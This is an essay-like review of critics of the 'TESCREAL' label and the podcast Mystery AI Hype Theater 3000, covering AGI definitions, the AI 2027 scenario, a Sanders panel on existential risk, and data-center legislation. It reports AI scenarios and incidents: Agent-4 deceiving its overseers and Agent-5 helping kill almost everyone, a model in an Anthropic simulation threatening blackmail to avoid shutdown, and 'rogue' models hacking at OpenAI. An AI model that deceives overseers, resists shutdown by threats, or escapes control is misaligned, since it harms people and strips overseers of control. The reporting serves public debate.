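The two sides also disagree about what was wrong with eugenics. Many transhumanists lean toward the view that the evil was states sterilizing people against their will, so someone who wants everyone free to choose a longer life or a sharper memory has rejected the worst part. Gebru and Torres lean toward the view that it was the ranking of human lives by supposed quality. Voluntary enhancement may keep that ranking, particularly when the rich can buy it and others can't. Neither view settles whether AI could kill everyone.

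### One bundle or seven movements?

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan concedes more to Gebru and Torres than the title suggests. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but Brennan writes that both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon get very strange, and that AI will greatly shape it. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find remarkably alike because both believe in elections and free speech.

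Brennan objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and many people donate both to malaria nets and to work on the risk of engineered pandemics. Brennan also argues that Torres treats philosophers' strange thought experiments as plans. Longtermists do discuss whether a tiny chance of preventing extinction could justify terrible acts, but mostly as a paradox they would like to resolve, and Brennan finds little evidence that anyone acts on it.

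The essay is weaker when Brennan turns to Torres's politics and argues that their critique comes from a complete rejection of technological progress. Even if that were true of Torres, it wouldn't follow from the *First Monday* paper, which recommends building AI for defined tasks. Brennan also doesn't address the paper's main charge, eugenics.

James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, has argued for transhumanism from the left since the early 2000s and wants enhancements to be available to everyone. The TESCREAL label covers both him and Andreessen, so it is a poor guide to a person's politics. In Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025), Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh discussed what they think is wrong with the acronym and what a non-"bourgeois" futurism would look like. They had already replied to Gebru and Torres in an essay with "Conspiracy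 Theories" in its title.

Gebru and Torres's claim is about the ideas that drive the race to AGI, so it doesn't require everyone in the bundle to agree. Globaia notes that many people near these movements reject some of the views, and that many who work on AI don't know how close they are to them. Focusing on ideas is reasonable, but it makes the label a poor way to judge individuals, and the podcast often uses it to judge them. In a later episode, Bender looked up the funders of a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, called it "TESCREAL through and through", and joked that this must now include the Gates Foundation, one of the donors. Hanna thought Bill Gates was just very impressed by AI.

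### Is it a family quarrel?

Andreessen lists existential risk among the ideas he regards as the enemy. When a viewer was surprised that Bostrom and Yudkowsky weren't among his patron saints, Hanna suggested that Andreessen was attacking them. Gebru agreed, but called it infighting in a family she didn't want to be near. In her view, such people cycle between utopia and apocalypse, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky happened to be in their apocalypse phase. She said they would all talk it over at some party and shake hands over tens of millions of dollars. Torres had argued in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that AI's boosters and doomers have common origins.

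Ahmed has a point that fear of an apocalypse hasn't stopped people in the TESCREAL bundle from trying to build AGI and has given them a reason to build it first. Anthropic fits that description well, since people worried about AI's dangers founded it and then turned it into one of the leading developers.

Andreessen's firm and AI safety advocates were still opponents later in 2024, when the firm campaigned against the California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom eventually vetoed. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to prevent disasters such as extinction, co-sponsored the bill. Knowing that both sides had once read the same science fiction would have been little help to a legislator deciding how to vote.

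Andreessen's list of enemies also includes tech ethics, which is Gebru's field. He groups Gebru with Bostrom because both would hold AI back, while she groups Bostrom with Andreessen because both expect AI to transform the world. Her grouping explains more about the history of Silicon Valley's ideas, but his fits better on the question of whether to slow AI down. Torres, who according to Brennan supports a possibly permanent moratorium on AI research, is much closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen on that question.

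*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) offers a better grouping, placing effective accelerationism and transhumanism together as expressions of the belief that technology is the best answer to every problem. It presents longtermism as a view that can lead either to warnings about existential risk or to the claim that humanity's future requires AGI.

### A new definition of AGI

In the 8 December 2025 episode of *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, "Defining AGI: Oops! All Eugenics", Bender and Hanna extended the charge of eugenics to the measurement of intelligence. They discussed a paper by 33 people, which the show notes call a "paper-shaped object". Its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, directs the Center for AI Safety.

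Hendrycks, Song and colleagues wrote *A Definition of AGI* (2025) to end arguments in which people mean different things by the term. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which many modern intelligence tests draw on. They divide intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, knowledge, memory and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

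Hanna looked up the theory's founders on Wikipedia. Cattell's page had a section on his views on race and eugenics. According to critics cited there, he devised a new religion called "Beyondism" and thanked white supremacists in a book about it. Carroll had signed the 1994 statement on intelligence that Bender traced when she criticized the "Sparks" paper. Bubeck's team removed the citation to that statement after Bender pointed out what it contained. She thought Hendrycks and colleagues would find a similar fix harder, because eugenics was "kinda the whole paper".

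Hanna then went further, arguing that the project would be eugenicist even if its founders had been blameless, because it quantifies intelligence and ranks people by it. Both hosts took the theory to be about *g*, the general factor that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They didn't mention Horn, who spent much of his career arguing that *g* doesn't exist. Hendrycks and colleagues do combine their scores for ten abilities into a single score, so the complaint about reducing intelligence to one number is partly fair, although they also stress how uneven the results are.

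However, they rank machines, and giving GPT-5 a score of 57% doesn't place any person above another. In a book extract published by Live Science, *Foolhardy at best and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, Bender and Hanna reply that rankings of people and of machines depend on the same idea of intelligence as a measurable quantity, and that people have used the promise of measuring it to justify inequality for more than a century. They are right about the history, but they go on to call all discussion of intelligence "race science all the way down", a charge that would also apply to a test of whether a chatbot can remember yesterday's conversation.

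Their technical objections were much better. Bender objected, as she had to the "Sparks" paper, that nobody had shown that tests made for people measure the same thing in a machine. She noted that a few lines of code can do one of the memory tasks, which is to add a number to a short list and reverse it. She also asked why speed should matter. A machine made of rocks and tides that could think as well as a person, but took geological ages to do it, would lose points. The history questions follow the exams that American high school students take for college credit, with separate categories for Europe, the United States and the world. Hanna wasn't surprised that a model trained on online study guides does well on them.

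*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) is more favorable. It credits the definition with setting a clear standard of comparison and drawing on a century of work on test construction, but finds it unclear whether a model that succeeds only when prompted should pass. It also calls for openness about how Hendrycks and colleagues adapted and weighted the tests. Each ability counts for a tenth of the score, so, oddly, a model that failed every test of speed would lose as much as one with no general knowledge.

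The hosts wondered who had judged the theory the "most empirically validated" model of human cognition. One answer is Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory and co-wrote the paper. He knows the evidence but is hardly neutral. Drawing on his field was still an improvement because, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out, AI researchers had until then argued about general intelligence largely without consulting the people who study it in humans.

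Bender began the episode by suggesting that Hendrycks and colleagues had heard Gebru and Mitchell's complaint that AGI is too vague to be a valid engineering goal, and had tried to hide the problem. They did answer part of the complaint, because anyone can now check a model against a list of tasks. Anyone who had announced in 2025 that AGI was already here would have had to explain why GPT-5 scored 57%. But a high score wouldn't show that a system is safe to use, which was what Gebru and Torres had wanted engineers to be able to test.

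## The AI 2027 scenario and the Sanders panel, 2025 to 2026

*AI 2027* is a website that tells a story about how AGI might arrive and what could happen next. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it on 3 April 2025 with four others, including the forecaster Eli Lifland and the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more fun. Bender and Hanna went through it on 21 April in *AGI* (2025).

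In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up AI research, and each generation helps build the next. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, steals one of the agents. During 2027 the agents go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating every human at every task. People at OpenBrain begin to suspect that the newest, Agent-4, is deceiving them, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using it.

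Readers then choose between two endings. In "race", the committee votes six to four to carry on. Agent-4's successor makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, fills the world with robot factories and kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In "slowdown", outside researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies and then build a safer model. The hosts focused on "race". Hanna spent only a few minutes on "slowdown", mostly laughing at the idea that questioning the copies separately could save the world.

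Kokotajlo and his colleagues admit that they took on "an impossible task", and compare it to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan. They thought that writing a full story would turn up questions they had missed. They also wanted to make concrete predictions and get critics to publish their disagreements, so that people could check years later who had been right. Hanna did not want to debate people whose every assumption she found absurd, and Bender said the show would ridicule them instead.

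### Objections to the scenario

Hanna called the numbers "completely made up", but for 2025 and 2026, at least, the forecasters had extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They described their later predictions as much less certain, and thought the leap from research engineer to superhuman could plausibly happen five times faster or slower than in the story. The title therefore implies more precision than the forecast has. Bender objected that a computer science degree covers testing and algorithm design as well as the grammar of programming languages, and she didn't believe that text-extruding machines were a few steps away from doing such work.

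Both hosts found the story hostile to China. One chapter is titled "China Wakes Up", and the Chinese side's most important move is a theft. Bender noticed footnotes explaining that some of the spies may be acting under duress, and took them as a sign that the writers knew how the story looked. The complaint is partly fair, but the bigger villain is OpenBrain, whose American managers persuade themselves that the danger has passed.

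Hanna, who studies protest, was most annoyed by a sentence about 10,000 people demonstrating against AI in Washington. That would be a small crowd for the city, where she recalled 300,000 marching against the Iraq war. She also thought that people protest about jobs, the economy and other pressures in their lives, and rarely about a technology itself. A viewer pointed out that the word "union" never appears in the scenario. Bender added that its president, who listens to his advisers and holds off on major action, sounds nothing like Donald Trump.

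They laughed hardest at a footnote in which Agent-5 decides not to rush into space, because a delay of a few years would lose only "a tiny sliver of the light cone". In physics, the future light cone of an event is everywhere that light from it could ever reach and, since nothing travels faster than light, everything the event could ever affect. Longtermists use the term loosely for all the stars and galaxies that a civilization starting from Earth could reach. Because the universe is expanding, each year of delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, and these are the sliver that Agent-5 gives up. Bender explained the light cone as the region that humanity occupies, which grows as our numbers grow, while Hanna tried starting it at the Cambrian explosion before giving up on an explanation.

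Bender's point holds despite the bad physics. She thought it very convenient that a superintelligence should reach the same conclusions as the rationalists who invented it, and Agent-5's reasoning is close to Bostrom's in *Astronomical Waste*. But Bostrom cared about the galaxies because of the people who might live there, while Agent-5 helps to kill everyone and wants the resources, which would be useful for almost any goal. The writers fear an AI that calculates like a longtermist but doesn't share longtermist values.

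At the end, Bender said that anyone who claims to do serious research on AI should be "shunning these people hard". She had noticed that *AI 2027* quotes OpenAI, and that reviewers at mainstream conferences expect researchers to test their work against OpenAI's models, so she thought the fringe was only a couple of steps from the center of the field. But researchers who followed her advice would ignore some of the few people in this argument who wrote down dates and numbers that others could check.

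### The forecasts so far

Early in 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded their own predictions for 2025. They found that progress on the measurable ones had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the events the scenario sets in late 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029.

One of AI 2027's misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model receives real bug reports from open-source software and has to write fixes that pass the projects' own checks. The scenario forecast a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best models that summer scored about 75%. The top score had reached 93.9% by May 2026, so models passed 85% less than a year later than forecast.

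The story also depends on a huge increase in computing power. OpenBrain trains Agent-1 with about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, 150 times the forecasters' estimate for GPT-4. Hanna couldn't see where the number came from, and she thought companies were already cutting back on data centers. The companies kept building, on such a scale that data centers became an issue in the 2026 midterm elections.

Hanna had also ridiculed the idea of "research taste". In the story's June 2027, the best human researchers no longer write code but are still better than the AIs at judging which experiments are worth running. She called this a fundamental misunderstanding of how research happens. The prediction about code may be coming true early. In April 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger said that the leading companies were using AI to write almost all of their code, though Hanna didn't believe it and asked for evidence.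 The prediction about taste is harder to judge because its date hasn't arrived. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that there was at least a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028, about a year later than in the story. Hanna said he had pulled the number out of nowhere.

Bender's doubts about programming look weaker than they did in April 2025. The hosts' complaints about politics don't depend on test scores, and later events have supported Hanna's remark about protest. Opposition to AI in 2026 grew out of fights over electricity bills, water and land. In October, community, labor, climate and environmental justice groups joined to oppose a single bill on data centers, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026). That coalition is much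 closer to her account of how people organize than a march against AI in general would be.

### The Sanders panel

In late April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". His guests were Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Krueger and two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. On 4 May the hosts played clips from it for Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher at Northeastern University, in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026).

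Krueger made the main case for worry, which was about agents, systems that companies design to act on their own for long periods, and not about chatbots. He said the leading companies have handed their coding to AI and are now trying to automate the research as well. He thought superintelligence might take two years, or five, and would be surprised if it took twenty. After that, he argued, people would lose their usefulness, then their power, and finally the resources they need to live, much as other species lose their habitats when humans want the land. Tegmark made the same point using the example of a trip to the Washington zoo, where the smartest species is outside the cages. Zeng disagreed with Krueger and hoped that AI could learn compassion, so the panelists differed more than the hosts' groans suggested.

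Hanna answered that humans like putting things in cages, and that this is a fact about humans rather than about intelligence. Bender pointed out that viruses and bacteria can kill us without being clever. She is right, but her example is awkward for the rest of her argument, because it shows that something can cause a pandemic without understanding or wanting anything.

Krueger also said that people keep announcing things AI will never do, when it can already do half of them and does the other half within a year. Maréchal asked whether he had any evidence for this. Hanna assumed he meant benchmarks, and objected that a good score on SWE-bench doesn't show that a model is good at real work. Bender added that the answers may have been in the training data, which the companies keep secret. Both objections are fair against any single score. But by Clark's figures, the best result on SWE-bench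 had risen from 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. If the models had become no better at programming, leaked answers would have to explain nearly all of that rise.

### Bombs, blackmail and blame

Sanders wanted a treaty on AI like those on nuclear weapons. Maréchal objected that nuclear weapons exist, whereas sentient superintelligence doesn't, and that nobody talks about bombs making decisions. In her view, talk of AI taking over shifts blame from the people who build, sell and profit from these systems to an imaginary being. Bender added that governments make promises about their own conduct in nuclear treaties, but an AI treaty would be about private companies.

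Bender's objection fails because governments often make treaties about what companies may do. In the Montreal Protocol, for example, they promised to phase out chemicals that private firms were making. Maréchal's contrast between bombs and agents is real, but it is also why Krueger worries, since an agent, unlike a bomb, may not stay where someone puts it. Neither Krueger nor Tegmark mentioned sentience in the clips the hosts played.

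The panel also criticized the companies. Sanders accused "the richest, most powerful people in the world" of building a runaway train, and Krueger said that firms were making their systems autonomous on purpose. Bender acknowledged that Krueger sounded as if he was holding them accountable, and suspected that this was how he had won Sanders over. Hanna made the argument more usefully by asking who decides to connect these systems to important infrastructure. She thought Krueger had left those people out.

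Tegmark's most dramatic example was an AI that found out it was about to be shut down and threatened to expose an executive's affair. Bender thought, correctly, that Anthropic had run the experiment, while Hanna wondered whether it was the Alignment Research Center or somebody at IBM. Anthropic tested its model in a simulation with an invented company and executive, so Bender's description of the test as interactive fiction is fairly accurate, though it doesn't settle what a model would do in a real situation.

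The OpenAI incident that summer, which the *Wall Street Journal* described as a hack by "rogue" models, was an answer of sorts.

Maréchal had said of superintelligence taking control that "it's not happening, because it's made up". A hack by models that are not superintelligent doesn't contradict that. But if "rogue" is a fair word for those models, Krueger's narrower worry that companies could lose control of their AI agents was no longer imaginary. It is harder now to dismiss the whole subject as fiction, though a skeptic can still think that losing control of agents is very far from causing extinction.

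People can also worry about what a machine does and still blame its maker. Florida's attorney general was suing OpenAI and wanted to hold Sam Altman personally liable, news that Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 offered as a "palate cleanser" in an episode that July. Someone who fears rogue models has good reason to welcome such a suit too.

### The dangers Maréchal named, and the money

Sanders ended by saying he expected his Senate colleagues to be talking about the most important issues facing humanity. Bender asked Maréchal what those were. She first listed the tech industry's takeover of the US government and the dismantling of democracy, the rule of law and human rights. She then listed National Guard troops in American cities, federal agents' treatment of immigrants, the war against Iran and its effect on oil prices, and the attack on the alliance with Europe. AI itself is barely on the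 list. Its connection to the other issues is political, because she thinks tech billionaires backed Trump to escape fairly modest regulation under Biden.

All of this could be true and the panel could still be right. If anything, her first item should worry Krueger, because a government that the tech industry controls would be a poor judge of when to stop it. A few minutes after Bender suggested that Krueger get "citation needed" tattooed on his forehead, Hanna added the danger of a financial bubble and said that AI investments make up 75% of the world economy. That can't be correct, because investment of every kind comes to only about a quarter of the world's output.

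Maréchal also worried that progressives, who dislike the tech industry, and effective altruists, who are quarreling with its right wing, were concluding that they are allies. She said effective altruists were making this easier by spending heavily on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. In 2024, POLITICO was already reporting that they were spending millions of dollars in Washington. On the other side, the AI and cryptocurrency lobbies put millions into the Illinois primaries in March 2026, and many of the Democrats they preferred lost, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers*.

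Money can explain why a think tank takes up a subject, but it explains Sanders less well. Maréchal had asked around Washington what changed his mind, and people could tell her only that he had become convinced at some point. He also hasn't dropped his old causes. With Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, he proposed a ban on new data centers until Congress had passed laws to make AI safe, share out its profits and keep it from raising electricity prices. The bill disappointed some people on the safety side, and Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* called it poorly thought out. Maréchal had told the hosts that no policy could serve both civil rights and the prevention of extinction, because the risk of extinction is made up. But a ban on data centers would please both people who fear for their water supply and people who fear superintelligence.

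### BAAJA and the "grifters"

Data centers were also the subject on 16 November 2026, two weeks after the midterm elections. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) is a bill to speed up permits for energy projects and other construction. Its sponsors, two Republican and two Democratic senators, say it would modernize the electrical grid, lower bills and get clean energy built faster. Its opponents see it as a gift to the AI industry. *Permitting the AI Bubble* (Johnson, 2026) lists the provisions they object to, including limits on the states' power to block projects that threaten water quality, and faster approval for power lines, with the cost falling on the customers who benefit. Those customers could be the data centers or everyone on the grid.

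The hosts linked to the *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026), which calls the bill a "backdoor bailout". The AI Now Institute, a critic of the tech industry, objects that BAAJA would override local, state and tribal authorities and give households only token protection from higher bills. The Heatmap News article *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) calls the data center provisions "neither all good nor all bad".

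In the notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), Bender and Hanna complain that when voters rejected the data center boom, leading Democrats responded by growing closer to the tech industry and to "'AI safety' grifters". The notes don't explain "grifters". The episode's artifacts are a Politico article about Democrats discussing AI safety before the 2028 election and an Anthropic post called "When AI Builds Itself", and the notes link back to the *AI 2027* episode. Given what they and Maréchal said in May, Bender and Hanna seem to mean that safety advocates raise money and win influence by warning of something that isn't real.

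It fits Anthropic best, since a company that sells AI has an obvious interest in making AI sound powerful. It fits badly with what other advocates are asking for. Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez and Representative Greg Casar are behind the Ban Superintelligence Act, which Wilkins (2026) describes in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. Companies working on advanced AI would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence and would have to open their data centers to it, and the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. The industry's allies would be unlikely to want such rules. Anyone who hopes to pause advanced AI also has a good reason to oppose BAAJA, because it would help companies build the data centers they use for training. Safety nonprofits do depend on donors who share their fears, but DAIR also asks for donations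 at the end of every episode, and that doesn't make Bender and Hanna grifters.

They had a better case against the Democrats. On 19 November, three days after the stream, the Senate passed BAAJA by 62 votes to 33, as Maloney (2026) reports in *The AI Land Grab Behind America's "Affordability" Bill*. Republicans held 53 seats, so at least nine of those votes came from the Democratic caucus. Yet other Democrats were already preparing many bills to restrict AI and data centers once the party takes control of Congress in January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).
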